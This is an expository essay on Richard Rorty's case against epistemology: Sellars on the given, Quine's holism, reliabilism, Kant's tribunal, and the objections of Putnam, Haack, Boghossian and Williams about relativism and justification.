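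How much this matters depends on what Rorty uses the history to show. If Descartes and Locke were responding to a real difficulty that physics had created about colors and the senses, then the problem of knowledge was not just the product of an optional metaphor. People who had never heard of an inner mirror would still have had to explain why the same lukewarm water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. The dispute between Malebranche and Arnauld is also awkward for Rorty, because in 1683 Arnauld rejected the view that ideas stand between the mind and the world, yet he continued to talk about ideas and representation.

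But even if Rorty misread Locke, he could still be right about what later philosophers believed. Reid's version of the tradition was very influential, and philosophers who inherited the veil of ideas from his reading of Locke faced the same problem they would have faced if Locke had held that view himself. Rorty's main argument that philosophy cannot, in Charles Taylor's (1995) phrase, "check the credentials of all truth claims" concerns what it takes to justify a belief, so it would be no weaker if Yolton were right about every author he discussed.

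## The difference between the cause of a belief and a reason for it

The question of why a traveler believes that a bridge is open can be about the cause of her belief or her reason for it. The cause involves her phone, the light from its screen and her brain, and describing it explains how she came to hold the belief. Her reason is that the county listed the bridge as open last night, which justifies the belief.

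A blow to the head might cause a man to believe that his brother is in Lisbon, but the blow is no reason to think so. He might also have a good reason to believe it, such as a postcard on his desk, and fail to draw the conclusion. In ordinary life, "because I read it on the county's website" can both explain a belief and justify it, so it is easy to offer an explanation where a justification is needed, or the reverse. Rorty thought that Locke had confused the two, and that the idea of a philosophical theory of knowledge grew out of this mistake.

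### Rorty's case against Locke

Rorty makes the charge on pages 139 to 148 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. To claim to know something is to claim to have a justified belief.
2. Only a reason can justify a belief, and a reason is a proposition, something true or false that a person could state and others could dispute.
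3. Locke's account of simple ideas describes how objects cause impressions in the mind.
4. An impression, considered as the effect of an object, is an event and not a proposition, so it cannot be a reason for anything.
5. So Locke's account does not show that any belief is justified.

The fourth step still allows the proposition that an impression occurred to support a belief. A doctor, for example, can reason from the fact that a patient is seeing double. But she has to know that fact first, and the double vision does not give her that knowledge just by occurring.

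Rorty took much of this from T. H. Green, a nineteenth-century Oxford philosopher. Green had accused the empiricists of confusing the question of what the simplest element of knowledge is with the question of what must happen in a human organism for it to know anything. Rorty grants that people sometimes defend a belief by mentioning their organs, as when a witness says she has good eyes. He denies that the order in which ideas arise in someone's mind could show which propositions support which. According to the philosopher James Tartaglia, Rorty believed this confusion of causation with justification had doomed the representationalist project from the start.

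Rorty thinks Locke missed the difference between the cause of a belief and a reason for it because he pictured the mind as something like a wax tablet, and took having an impression to be already a kind of knowing. Suppose a ring with a lion on it presses into soft wax. The lion-shaped dent it leaves is not a judgment that the ring has a lion on it, or that there was a ring at all. A person who looks at the wax can make that judgment, and Rorty accordingly attributes the knowing to the eye that observes the tablet rather than to the tablet.

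One could add an inner eye that reads the dents, but the same question arises about the eye. If reading a dent only means acquiring another dent, nobody has judged anything. If it means judging that the dent is lion-shaped, the account assumes the ability to judge, which it was supposed to explain. Rorty adds that Locke could not include such a reader, because he hoped to describe the mind as a kind of mechanism.

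Rorty connects the tablet with a contrast between knowledge *of* things and knowledge *that* something is so. A person can know Paris, and she can also know that Paris is on the Seine. Unlike a city, a proposition can be true or false, and other propositions can follow from it. Rorty says Locke followed Aristotle in treating knowledge of objects as basic. On that view, it makes sense to examine the understanding to find out which objects it can take in. If knowledge is instead a relation to propositions, that project looks odd, because what people say they know ranges from "this is red" to "E = mc²" to "I shall marry Jane," and it is hard to see what a single study of the mind could tell us about all three. Huetter (2023) describes this part of Rorty's book as a history of the transition from "knowledge of" to "knowledge that," which Rorty says Kant only half completed.

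This reading of Locke is shakier than Rorty lets on. Locke defined knowledge as perceiving the agreement or disagreement of ideas, and to perceive that white is not black is surely to know *that* something is so. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a better case against Locke in his 1956 London lectures, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He pointed out that when Locke discusses abstract ideas, he asks only how people come to think of general kinds such as color or triangle. Locke assumes that anyone who has the sensation of a specific quality, such as white, is thereby aware of that quality. He therefore treats the sensation of white as both an effect of the snowball and a thought about whiteness. That is the mistake Rorty has in mind, and Locke makes it whatever he believed about propositions.

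The word "impression" helps to hide the difference between the cause of a belief and a reason for it. Rorty quotes Sellars's distinction between two senses of "an impression of a red triangle." In one sense, the impression is a red and triangular item, which someone knows immediately to exist and to be red and triangular. In the other, it is the *knowing* that such an item exists. The item can have three sides and a cause in the retina, but only the knowledge, which has no sides, can be a premise. A philosopher who switches between the two senses will seem to have found something that the world causes in us and that is also evidence about the world.

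A review of Rorty's book in Partisan Review (1984) objected that he treated all epistemology as if it relied on Locke's mental pictures. The reviewer argued that a theory of knowledge needs only believers and beliefs that can be true of the world, and that a belief might be a disposition to utter certain sentences and act in certain ways. This objection seems right about the tablet. But someone who gives up mental pictures still has to explain how experience supports belief, and Sellars's argument applies to many explanations that don't involve pictures.

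### Sellars on the given

Many empiricists in the first half of the twentieth century held that perceiving begins with *sense data*, such as a red patch in the visual field. They thought a person might be wrong that there is a tomato in front of her, but not that she is sensing something red and round, so knowledge of the world could rest on sense data. Sense data are one version of *the given*, experience that is supposed to justify beliefs without itself depending on concepts or other beliefs.

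Sellars began with a dilemma. What people sense, on this theory, are particular things such as patches, but what people know are facts, such as that a patch is red. If sensing is an encounter with a patch, it is not yet knowledge. If it is knowledge, its object is a fact about the patch. He then argued that the classical theory commits its defenders to three claims that cannot all be true:

- **A.** If a person senses a red patch, she knows without inference that the patch is red.
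- **B.** Nobody has to learn to sense red patches.
- **C.** People do have to learn to know that something is thus-and-so.

If everyone can sense red from birth, and sensing red includes knowing that something is red, then everyone can know a fact from birth. This contradicts C, the claim that the ability to know facts is acquired. *Wilfrid Sellars' critique of sense data theories* (2026) treats the dilemma and this inconsistent triad as Sellars' two main criticisms of sense data theory.

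Someone who gives up B can no longer identify sensing with ordinary experiences like feeling an itch, which babies have without being taught. Giving up C means accepting that people can classify things before they have learned any classifications, which most empiricists had denied. Giving up A means accepting that having a sensation is not knowing anything. Sellars gives up A, but he still holds that a baby has sensations of red triangles and that nobody could see a red triangle without them.

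He also had an explanation of why A had seemed so attractive. Any experience of seeming to see a tomato could be misleading, so philosophers looked for something that couldn't be. They noticed that it makes no sense to call a sensation mistaken, and concluded that sensations were perfectly safe evidence. But if it makes no sense to call a sensation inaccurate, it makes no sense to call it accurate either, so the fact that sensations are never mistaken doesn't make them a good basis for knowledge.

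The triad shows only that three claims conflict. It doesn't show that C is true, so a philosopher who believes in innate concepts could escape by denying C. Sellars needed a further argument against this position, and he drew part of it from a story about a necktie shop. John, a young man, has learned his colors by daylight. After the shop gets electric lighting, he holds up a tie and calls it green. A neighbor takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue. John eventually learns to say, indoors, that the tie *looks* green.

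Sellars argued that "this looks green" is a more sophisticated remark than "this is green," though it may seem to report a simpler and safer fact. The experience of seeing that a tie is green involves the claim that it is green. Someone who says "I see that it is green" endorses that claim, while someone who says "it looks green" mentions it without endorsing it. So a person needs the concept of being green to think that something looks green. To have that concept, they must know something about the conditions in which people can tell colors by looking. Sellars concluded that nobody can have the concept of green without having many others.

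This is persuasive about looks, but it does not quite establish C, because concepts that a person can only have together could still be innate. The story does count against the view that experience supplies items of knowledge, each of which a person could have without knowing anything else.

### The space of reasons

Sellars thought that neither sensing a color nor reliably reporting it is enough for knowing that something has it. Suppose Jones says "this is green" when and only when he is looking at something green in ordinary light. A thermometer is reliable about temperature in much the same way, but it doesn't know anything. For Sellars, Jones's report expresses knowledge only if it has authority *and* he recognizes that authority. It has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there. To recognize this, Jones must know that such reports from him are reliable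 signs of green things.

Sellars's account seems circular, because Jones needs general knowledge about his reliability before he can know by observation that anything is green, and it seems he could have acquired that general knowledge only by observation. Sellars replied that Jones can have spent years saying "this is green" out of trained habit, without expressing any knowledge. Later he remembers those occasions and uses them as evidence that he is reliable. He must now know that they happened as he remembers, but he need not have known it at the time. Similarly, an adult may recall an uncle's behavior at a wedding long ago and realize only now that the uncle was drunk.

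The more important part of Sellars's answer is that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons," where people justify their claims or at least could do so if asked, rather than to describe it empirically. Similarly, when we say that a driver has the right of way, we are stating what she is entitled to do and what other drivers owe her, not describing her car as we would by giving its speed or color. To say that she *knows* the bridge is open likewise gives her a standing. She may assert it, others may rely on it, and she should have something to say if somebody challenges her.

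Robert Brandom, who developed this side of Sellars's thought, adds that a reliable response becomes a judgment only when it is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things may be as accurate as any child. But a child who says "red" commits herself to the claim that the thing is colored and not green all over, and she can use her remark as a reason for something else.

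Sellars still thought that other empirical claims rest on observation reports, but that these reports depend in turn on general knowledge about when to trust them. He wanted to replace the picture of knowledge as having a fixed foundation with one of knowledge as an enterprise that can put any claim in question, "though not all at once."

### A child in pain

Sellars held that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair," a view he called *psychological nominalism*. A natural objection is that babies are aware of things before they learn language. It seems absurd to say that a baby who has an earache but has never heard the word "pain" isn't aware of anything.

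Rorty answers on pages 182 to 192 by distinguishing two meanings of "awareness". The first is the ability to respond differently to different stimuli, which he grants to rats, amoebas and computers. The second is knowledge in Sellars's sense, which he reserves for creatures that can use some sentences to justify others. The child so far has only the first. Rorty does not deny that she feels pain, or that it feels the same to her before and after she learns to talk. He says language lets her join a community whose members exchange justifications, but doesn't improve the quality of her experience.

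Rorty also grants that the child knows what pain is *like*. But she does not know what *sort* of thing pain is, which requires connecting it with other things, such as injuries and medicine. He argues that the first kind of knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for the second. A baby may know what red is like without knowing that it is a color. A person blind from birth may know that red is a color, that it differs from blue and that ripe tomatoes have it, without knowing what red is like.

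A photoelectric cell responds to red, as a baby does, but we credit only the baby with knowing what red is like. Rorty explains that the child will one day report such things without inference, so we speak of her as if she already belonged to the community of speakers. He points out that babies also respond to a shortage of oxygen in the air, but we don't say that they know what oxygen is. He extends this argument to animals, where it goes wrong. Pigs do better than koalas on intelligence tests, he says, but it is easier to imagine talking to a koala's face, so people slaughter pigs and form societies to protect koalas. He concludes that attributing feelings to an animal is little more than a reminder that hurting it is prohibited.

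The observation about koalas may well be true, but evidence about feelings also changes what people prohibit. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older patients do. Research on the infants' stress responses helped change the practice, and doctors adopted a rule they had not already held.

There are also cases between responding to a stimulus and justifying a sentence. In the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example, a dog chases a cat toward an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, and the dog stands barking up the oak. The dog has made a mistake, which it could correct if the cat moved in the maple. An amoeba drawing back from acid does nothing comparable. Rorty could reply that being wrong is not the same as being unjustified, and that nobody asks a dog for its reasons. That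 would defend Sellars's account of justification, but the claim about states requires only that the dog has an inner state that misrepresents the cat's position, and the reply leaves open whether it does.

If knowing means being able to take responsibility for a claim, the child in pain does not know anything. But many philosophers see no reason to accept that condition, even for adults.

### Whether the process matters

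In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to say when a belief is justified without using words such as "reason," "evidence" or "know." His answer, *reliabilism*, is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. If the belief is inferred from other beliefs, those must also be justified. He explicitly declined to assume that a person with a justified belief can state a justification, or even that she has one. If he is right, the second step of Rorty's argument is false, and a causal story about perception may be what a theory of justification needs.

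Goldman argued, partly by counterexample, that whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. A student named Humperdink has learned from an incompetent logic teacher, Elmer Fraud, that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. He believes one such statement for that reason. Its seventh part is "I exist," so the statement must be true whenever he believes it, but he hasn't noticed this. His belief cannot be false, yet it is unjustified because of how he came to hold it. Examining the logical relations between the statement and his existence would not reveal this problem.

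A follower of Sellars can accept that a reason justifies a person's belief only if she actually holds the belief for that reason, and that this is partly a causal matter. But accepting this rules out any reading of Rorty on which causes are irrelevant to justification.

Sellars would have resisted the rest. He called it "a radical mistake" to think that facts about knowledge can be analyzed without remainder into facts of other kinds, and compared it to the supposed fallacy of defining "good" in non-moral terms. Goldman could reply that his theory explains what makes beliefs justified, not what the word "justified" means. In the same way, a utilitarian who says that an act is right if it produces the most happiness is explaining what makes acts right, not defining "right." Similarly, a driver's right of way concerns what she may do, but at a four-way stop she can have it because she got there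 first, whether or not she noticed.

The best Sellarsian answer is a case in which the believer has no idea that the process behind his belief is reliable. In one such case, a man suddenly begins to have accurate hunches about which city the president is in. He has never checked them and has no reason to think that anyone has such a power. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this *clairvoyance problem* among the most important for the theory. Most people judge that the man should not believe his hunches, which suggests that reliability is not enough for justification.

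The *generality problem* also arises, because the process behind the traveler's belief can be described as reading, reading a county notice, or reading a small screen in glare. These differ in reliability, so a theorist has to say which one counts. Brandom raises a version of this problem with fake barns. A man is looking at a real barn in a county full of convincing façades, but the rest of the state has hardly any. He is reliable at spotting barns across the state but not within the county. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this does not undermine every account of knowledge based on objective probabilities. He defends one on which a belief must track the truth, with tracking defined by conditional probabilities. Roughly, the person must be likely to believe the proposition if it is true and unlikely to believe it if it is false.

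Sellars faces the generality problem too, because he needs Jones's color reports to be reliable in standard conditions, and one can ask which conditions those are and how finely to describe them. The clairvoyant case is a better objection because it applies only to reliabilism. But it shows at most that something besides reliability matters when a person has no reason to trust a new and peculiar power, not that everyone who knows anything must know that she is reliable. Most people would say that a four-year-old who sees that her cup is green knows that it is green, even though she has never considered how reliably she identifies colors. Sellars must either deny that she knows this or credit her with an understanding of standard conditions that she could hardly have.

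Reliabilism defends Locke only in part. If bodies do produce simple ideas in a regular way, as he supposed, a reliabilist can say that beliefs based on those ideas are justified. But Locke wanted to know *how the mind can tell* that its ideas agree with things, and a process can be reliable even if no one can tell that it is.

### Experience as a reason

Another group of critics attacks the fourth step, that impressions are only events. When the traveler looks at the barrier, her experience presents the road as closed. The experience therefore has content, and can agree or conflict with her belief in a way that a dent or a blow to the head cannot. So these critics ask why the experience itself can't be her reason.

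Sellars partly supports these critics. He describes an experience of seeing that something is green as involving a claim "evoked or wrung from the perceiver" by the object. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) argues against Brandom that Sellars gives experience more than a causal role in knowledge.

A Sellarsian can respond with a dilemma. If an experience has no content, it can't support one belief over another. If it has content, it presents the world as being a certain way, and one can ask what justifies it. The second half of the dilemma is doubtful, because an experience can present things as being some way without being the sort of state that a person has to justify. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and that doesn't make her unreasonable.

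A better response is that an experience needs more than content to support a belief. A daydream that the bridge is open also has content, but it supports no belief. The critic must therefore explain how seeing differs from daydreaming. If the answer is that sight is usually accurate, the critic is relying on reliabilism. If the answer is that the traveler understands what seeing is and when to trust it, Sellars can agree, because an experience that supports belief only with the help of such understanding is not a case of the given. The critic can still say that perceptual experience simply presents its content as fact, and that this entitles a person to believe it unless she has grounds for doubt. That position is coherent, though it treats some of what Sellars wanted explained as a brute fact about perception.

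Sellars can therefore accept that experiences justify beliefs, so long as the justification depends on other things the person knows. Rorty's version is harder to defend because he goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, his mature view denies that we have any relation to the world other than a causal one. The case against the given supports only the weaker claim that a bare sensation is not a reason, and an experience with content may be more than a bare sensation.

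The weakest step, though, is the second, that only a reason the believer could state can justify a belief. The distinction between causes and reasons does not establish it. Humperdink's belief is unjustified because of what caused it, and the four-year-old seems to know the color of her cup even though she couldn't argue that her eyesight is reliable. Rorty could fall back on the narrower claim that when people argue about what they know, they must offer one another reasons and not just causes. That is true, but a theory of how perception works could still help explain why some beliefs amount to knowledge and others don't.

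## Philosophy as a tribunal, and knowledge as a social practice

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant criticized Locke, as Rorty would two centuries later. Locke's "physiology" of the understanding traced ideas to their origins in experience, but it had not ended metaphysicians' disputes about the soul and the beginning of the world. Kant proposed a tribunal, which he called the critique of pure reason. In it, reason would examine itself and follow unchanging laws to confirm its lawful claims and dismiss its groundless ones.

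Kant's tribunal had a narrower jurisdiction than Rorty's account suggests. Kant wanted to know what reason can find out independently of all experience, and therefore whether metaphysics is possible. In a footnote to his first preface, he declares that everything must submit to criticism, and that religion and law arouse suspicion when they claim to be exempt. But in the same footnote he finds no fault with mathematics and physics, which he thought rested on a secure foundation. He still wanted to explain *why* they are secure, and Rorty objects mainly to that explanation.

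### What the mind receives and what it adds

Kant held that knowledge requires both *intuitions* and *concepts*. Intuitions are what the mind receives when something affects it, such as the colors and shapes a traveler sees when she reaches a barrier. Concepts are what the mind uses to think about what it has received, as when she takes those colors and shapes to be one solid object blocking the road. In Kant's phrase, thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind. He called the combining of intuitions and concepts *synthesis*.

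This division let Kant explain how people can be confident that every event has a cause when experience shows them only that the events they have met so far had causes. He argued that the concept of a cause is one of the mind's own contributions. The mind organizes whatever it receives under that concept, so nobody will ever experience an event without a cause. Similarly, if a census form is valid only when the age box contains a number, a clerk who knows this rule can say before any household replies that every valid form will give an age, but he can't say what the ages will be.

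Rorty argues that a theory of knowledge, as a discipline separate from psychology, needs this division. Philosophers do not run experiments, so if they are to judge other people's claims to knowledge, they need something to study that does not depend on those claims. The mind's own contribution seems ideal because it stays the same whatever experience brings. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty says that without a line between what is "given" and what is "added by the mind", we would not know what a "rational reconstruction" of our knowledge was. Philosophers could still describe how people form beliefs, but psychologists already do that.

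On pages 148 to 155 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty charges Kant with confusing predication with synthesis. To predicate is to say something of something. A traveler does this when she judges that the road is closed, and she can defend her judgment by citing other judgments. Synthesis is a process inside her mind, most of which she never notices. Rorty thinks Kant saw that knowledge is of propositions, but then explained judging as combining inner representations. Kant could instead have treated a person as a black box that emits sentences, and looked for the justification of those sentences in the person's surroundings and in what other people say. "How is knowledge possible?" would then have been a question like "How are telephones possible?", which asks how to build something that does the job.

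Rorty also asks how Kant could know that the mind receives many separate intuitions and unifies them. Kant held that we are never conscious of intuitions before synthesis, so he can't have observed them in that state. Rorty suggests that he took this assumption from Locke and Hume. Kant would answer that only this assumption explains how we know necessary truths, but that answer works only if we can know our own minds' activities more easily than we can know objects. Kant's preface supports Rorty here. Kant writes that he need not look far to study reason, because he finds it in himself, and that nothing in this field can escape us.

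Today there is better evidence that the mind assembles what it receives. Each retina has roughly a hundred million receptors, and something in the visual system has to combine their responses. But physiologists discovered this, so a philosopher who relies on it uses some of the science that the theory of knowledge was supposed to ground.

The charge of confusion is less convincing. Kant separated the question of what understanding and reason can know apart from experience from that of how the faculty of thought is itself possible. He called the first his chief question and said his answer to it would stand even if his account of the faculty failed to convince. This is close to the distinction between justification and explanation that Rorty accuses the tradition of missing. Kant's real difficulty is that he needs the two ingredients for his chief question too, and he has no independent way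 to show where one ends and the other begins.

### Quine on changing one's mind

In the twentieth century, many empiricists moved Kant's division from the mind to language. *Synthetic* statements, such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street," are true because of how the world is. *Analytic* statements, such as "no bachelor is married," are true because of what their words mean. Scientists could study the synthetic statements and philosophers the analytic ones.

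Rudolf Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928) was the most ambitious attempt to rebuild talk about the world from immediate experience and logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) admired the attempt and explained why it failed. Carnap wanted to assign qualities such as colors to points in space and time in the simplest way overall. But whether "quality *q* is at point *x*" is true then depends on the whole assignment. That sentence cannot be translated on its own into reports of experience, because Carnap's method gives no way to eliminate the words "is at".

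Quine concluded that statements about the world face experience together, "only as a corporate body." The history of the planet Uranus illustrates what he meant. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers predicted its path from Newton's laws (*N*), a list of the other planets and their masses (*P*), and records of where Uranus had been (*R*). Their prediction was that Uranus would keep to that path (*U*), but it drifted away. Logic allows only this inference:

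If *N*, *P* and *R* are all true, then *U* is true. *U* is false. So *N*, *P* and *R* are not all true.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers could not tell which assumption behind the prediction was false, and they considered changing each. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of the planet's motion in 1821, distrusted the oldest records and left them out. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, suspected that gravity might not follow Newton's law exactly at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and the records, assumed there was an unknown planet, and calculated where it should be. In September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

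Le Verrier later found that Mercury's orbit also turns slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. He again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. So astronomers replaced Newton's theory after a failed prediction very similar to the one that had led them to add a planet.

Someone determined to keep *N*, *P* and *R* could even have insisted that every astronomer was hallucinating. Quine held that one can keep any statement, whatever happens, by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision. Physicists had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or not true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

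Quine argued that experience confirms statements only together, and he used this to attack the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" had meant "begat." This suggests that the truth of each statement has a factual part and a linguistic part, and that the factual part is zero in analytic statements. For an empiricist, the factual part would have to be the range of experiences that confirm the statement. But if Quine is right, no single statement has its own range, so analytic statements can't be defined as those whose factual part is zero.

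H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people can still tell disbelief from failure to understand. If a man says that his three-year-old neighbor understands advanced logic, we don't believe him, but if he says that the child is an adult, we don't know what he means. The distinction seems right, and holism alone doesn't rule out a rough version of it. But Rorty's opponents need something stronger, a body of truths that no scientific discovery could overturn, and the example of excluded middle suggests that even logic may not qualify.

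### How Rorty joins Quine to Sellars

Sellars had argued that bare experience justifies nothing, which undermines the idea that knowledge has a pure ingredient the mind receives, and Quine undermined the idea that it has a pure ingredient the mind or language adds. Rorty reads both as attacking the distinction between what is received and what is added. He restates their questions as one about how our peers know which of our assertions to take on our word and which to check. They take a woman's word about her headache, and they no longer ask for proof that bachelors are unmarried. Rorty holds that both kinds of statement seem certain because nobody disputes them, and that we don't need to explain this by a special relation between the mind and a sensation or a meaning.

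He thinks they share the premise that "we understand knowledge when we understand the social justification of belief" (p. 170). If that premise is true, accuracy of representation adds nothing to an explanation of knowledge.

Neither Quine nor Sellars quite argues that knowledge is a social practice. Quine's holism concerns how beliefs bear on one another, and a castaway with no one to talk to would face the same choices about which beliefs to revise when a prediction failed. Quine also kept a tribunal, though a very different one from Kant's. He wrote that our statements face "the tribunal of sense experience," and that the edge of our system of beliefs must be kept in line with experience. Sellars is closer to Rorty, because he thought that knowing involves being able to justify what one says. But he also required Jones's color reports to be reliable signs of green things, which depends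 on Jones's relation to green things as well as to his listeners.

The philosopher Susan Haack made a similar objection. According to Kitchen's *Foundationalism, Representationalism, and Truth*, she accepts that Sellars and Quine force us to fundamentally rethink the theory of knowledge, but she denies that they affect its core. One can give up the given and the analytic-synthetic distinction and still ask whether our standards of evidence tend to lead us to the truth.

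Rorty calls his view *epistemological behaviorism*. He defines it as explaining people's rationality and their authority as knowers by "what society lets us say," and not the reverse (p. 174). For Rorty, to say that astronomers know about eclipses is to describe their standing among people who exchange reasons, and no further fact about their minds explains that standing. Most people would instead say that we let astronomers speak with authority about eclipses because they know about them. Rorty's view has little to do with behaviorism in psychology, since he does not deny that people have pains and thoughts.

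### A doctor who was right

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis was working at a maternity clinic in Vienna where many women died of fever after giving birth. He came to think that doctors were carrying something from the dissecting room on their hands, and in May he made them wash in a solution of chlorinated lime. Deaths fell from about 18 percent of mothers in April to about 2 percent in June. Many leading doctors rejected his explanation for years. Some people supported him, but suppose no one had.

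Rorty does not define truth as agreement, so he can say that Semmelweis was right and that dirty hands were killing women whatever doctors believed. It is harder for him to say that Semmelweis was justified. Semmelweis seems to have had excellent reasons for his claim even while his peers rejected it. Yet Rorty later called warrant "a sociological matter," which suggests that someone whose peers all reject his claim has no warrant for it.

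A better version of Rorty's view would appeal to a community's standards instead of its verdicts. Viennese doctors already counted deaths and compared wards, and by those standards Semmelweis had a strong case. Similarly, a chess player may be right that a move is legal even if her opponent and the referee both deny it, because the rules allow it. This version allows a dissenter to be right, but it also means that everyone in the community can be wrong about what their standards support, and about whether fewer women died in June. "What society lets us say" must then mean what society's rules would support, given the facts.

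A dissenter may also reject the standards themselves. On pages 327 to 333, Rorty discusses the dispute between Galileo, who argued that the earth moves, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who accepted Copernicus's system as a device for calculation but not as literal truth. Tartaglia explains in *Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine Itself?* that Rorty thinks they disagreed about whether Scripture counts as evidence in astronomy, and that no wider set of standards then existed that could have settled the question. Galileo "won the argument," and we call him rational because we are his heirs, but we might judge differently if Bellarmine had won.

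Paul Boghossian replies to Rorty in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that Galileo and Bellarmine shared one set of standards, and there is good evidence that they did. In 1611 Bellarmine asked the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome about Galileo's telescopic discoveries, and they confirmed most of them, including the phases of Venus, which Ptolemy's system could not accommodate. But the observations also fit Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth, so they did not show that the earth moves. The shared standards therefore counted against Ptolemy, but Rorty may be right that they did not settle how to treat the Psalms.

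### Relativism and self-refutation

Rorty defined relativism as the view that every belief on a topic is as good as every other, and he said that nobody holds it. He didn't hold it himself, since he thought Galileo's astronomy much better than Bellarmine's. He preferred to call himself *ethnocentric*, meaning that people can only judge by the standards they have, and that modern liberals should use theirs without apology. Haack called this tribalism. Tartaglia, who defends Rorty, thinks "relativist" is still a fair label, because on Rorty's account a belief is justified only to some audience.

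*Pining Away in the Midst of Plenty*, a Hedgehog Review piece otherwise hostile to Rorty, points out that not every form of relativism has logical problems. Boghossian argues that Rorty's does. Someone who holds that nothing is justified absolutely, but only according to a system of principles, must still accept some system. Its principles will include claims like "if it looks to you as if Jupiter has moons, then in normal conditions you are justified in believing that it does." Such a principle states what is justified without mentioning a system, so the relativist has to accept principles that he thinks are false.

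Tartaglia answers that Rorty can treat the principles as relative to purposes. Trusting one's eyes is a good rule for predicting where Jupiter's moons will be, and communities with other purposes may have other rules. This removes the contradiction, but it brings back a test that depends on more than agreement, because a community can't decide whether a rule serves its purpose. A rule for predicting eclipses fails if the predicted eclipses don't occur, even if everyone accepts the rule.

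Hilary Putnam made the best-known charge of self-refutation. He accused Rorty of claiming to see, from a God's-eye view, that no such view exists. If no one can compare human beliefs with reality from outside, Rorty can't have discovered this by making the comparison himself. Rorty replied that he was suggesting what we should try, and no longer claiming knowledge. Tartaglia rejects this reply, and it does look like an evasion, because a suggestion needs reasons. But Rorty could have answered more simply that "Nobody has found a way to test beliefs without relying on other beliefs" is an ordinary generalization about the history of inquiry, which a person can assert without a God's-eye view.

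Epistemological behaviorism has more trouble when judged by its own test. Most of Rorty's peers in 1979 did not accept his view. If their verdict determined whether it was justified, it was unjustified. If he could appeal against their verdict to standards that they shared, he was in the same position as Semmelweis and needed the same distinction between standards and verdicts.

Putnam also thought that standards and practices correct each other. Voparil (2026) quotes him calling this a "virtuous" circle, or rather a spiral. So he agreed with Rorty that there is no starting point outside our practices, but he denied that a majority decides what is warranted. When Rorty said that a reform is an improvement if it comes to seem clearly better to us, Putnam objected that if fascists won, their reforms would seem better to them. Rorty answered that "us" means people whom we could recognize as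 better versions of ourselves, not whoever happens to win. This answers the objection about fascists, but it helps less with a reformer whose standards most of us can't yet recognize as an improvement.

### Whether anyone could live with it

Haack argues that a person who thought standards of evidence were mere convention could follow them only cynically. Haack (1997) also assembled a dialogue from the writings of Rorty and of Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. In it, Rorty says that inquiry has no constraints "save conversational ones." Peirce's reply comes from an essay in which he asked for a method that would let something other than human opinion determine our beliefs.

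Rorty thought that the cynicism would not follow. People don't become half-hearted about democracy when they learn that no philosopher has proved it superior to dictatorship, because they can compare what the two are like to live under. He thought the same of physics and witchcraft. Kitchen adds that Haack's own position requires her to show that evidence that is good by our standards indicates truth, and argues that she fails to. Even so, the comparison with witchcraft works because antibiotics cure infections that spells don't, and the fact that they do is not a conversational constraint in any ordinary sense.

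Jürgen Habermas, whom Voparil also quotes, asked why anyone who has replaced truth with "validity-for-us" should seek agreement beyond her own group. Rorty answered that liberals want to extend "us" as far as they can. That describes his own community well, but it gives a group that doesn't want to extend "us" no reason to do so.

In The New York Review of Books, Bernard Williams agreed that Rorty was no relativist but doubted that Rorty's view could be true in its own terms. Pragmatists judge sentences by how well they work. Scientists' belief that they are finding out about a world that was there before them does well by this test, because it helps keep them going. Rorty conceded that it is overwhelmingly convenient to say that physics describes a world that is already there. Williams asked why, then, Rorty kept telling people not to say it.

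Rorty usually answered that he had no quarrel with ordinary remarks, such as a geologist's statement that there were mountains before there were people. He rejected the further idea that a match between our words and the world explains why our theories succeed. Williams had foreseen a similar answer, that philosophy misleads us, and he replied that physics encourages the same thoughts. Scientists explain why an electron micrograph is a reliable record of a cell, and why an older theory got some predictions right and others wrong. Rorty could accept such explanations as more science. But they explain why people are right about something by describing how their instruments are related to it, and Rorty implies on page 170 that we don't need to do this.

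### What a modest theory of knowledge can do

Morton (1985), in *Comment on Rorty*, thought Rorty's whole attack was aimed at "a pretty small target": Descartes on one disputed reading, Bertrand Russell briefly in the 1920s, and a few incautious people in Vienna. He granted that nobody can ground all knowledge on foundations beyond doubt. But he said Rorty got from there to the end of epistemology by stretching an optical metaphor, assuming that epistemologists need a particular theory of truth and reference, and appealing to heroes who shared enemies but not arguments. Morton wrote that people still have real questions about how best to find things out, and that their work on those questions from within "is called epistemology."

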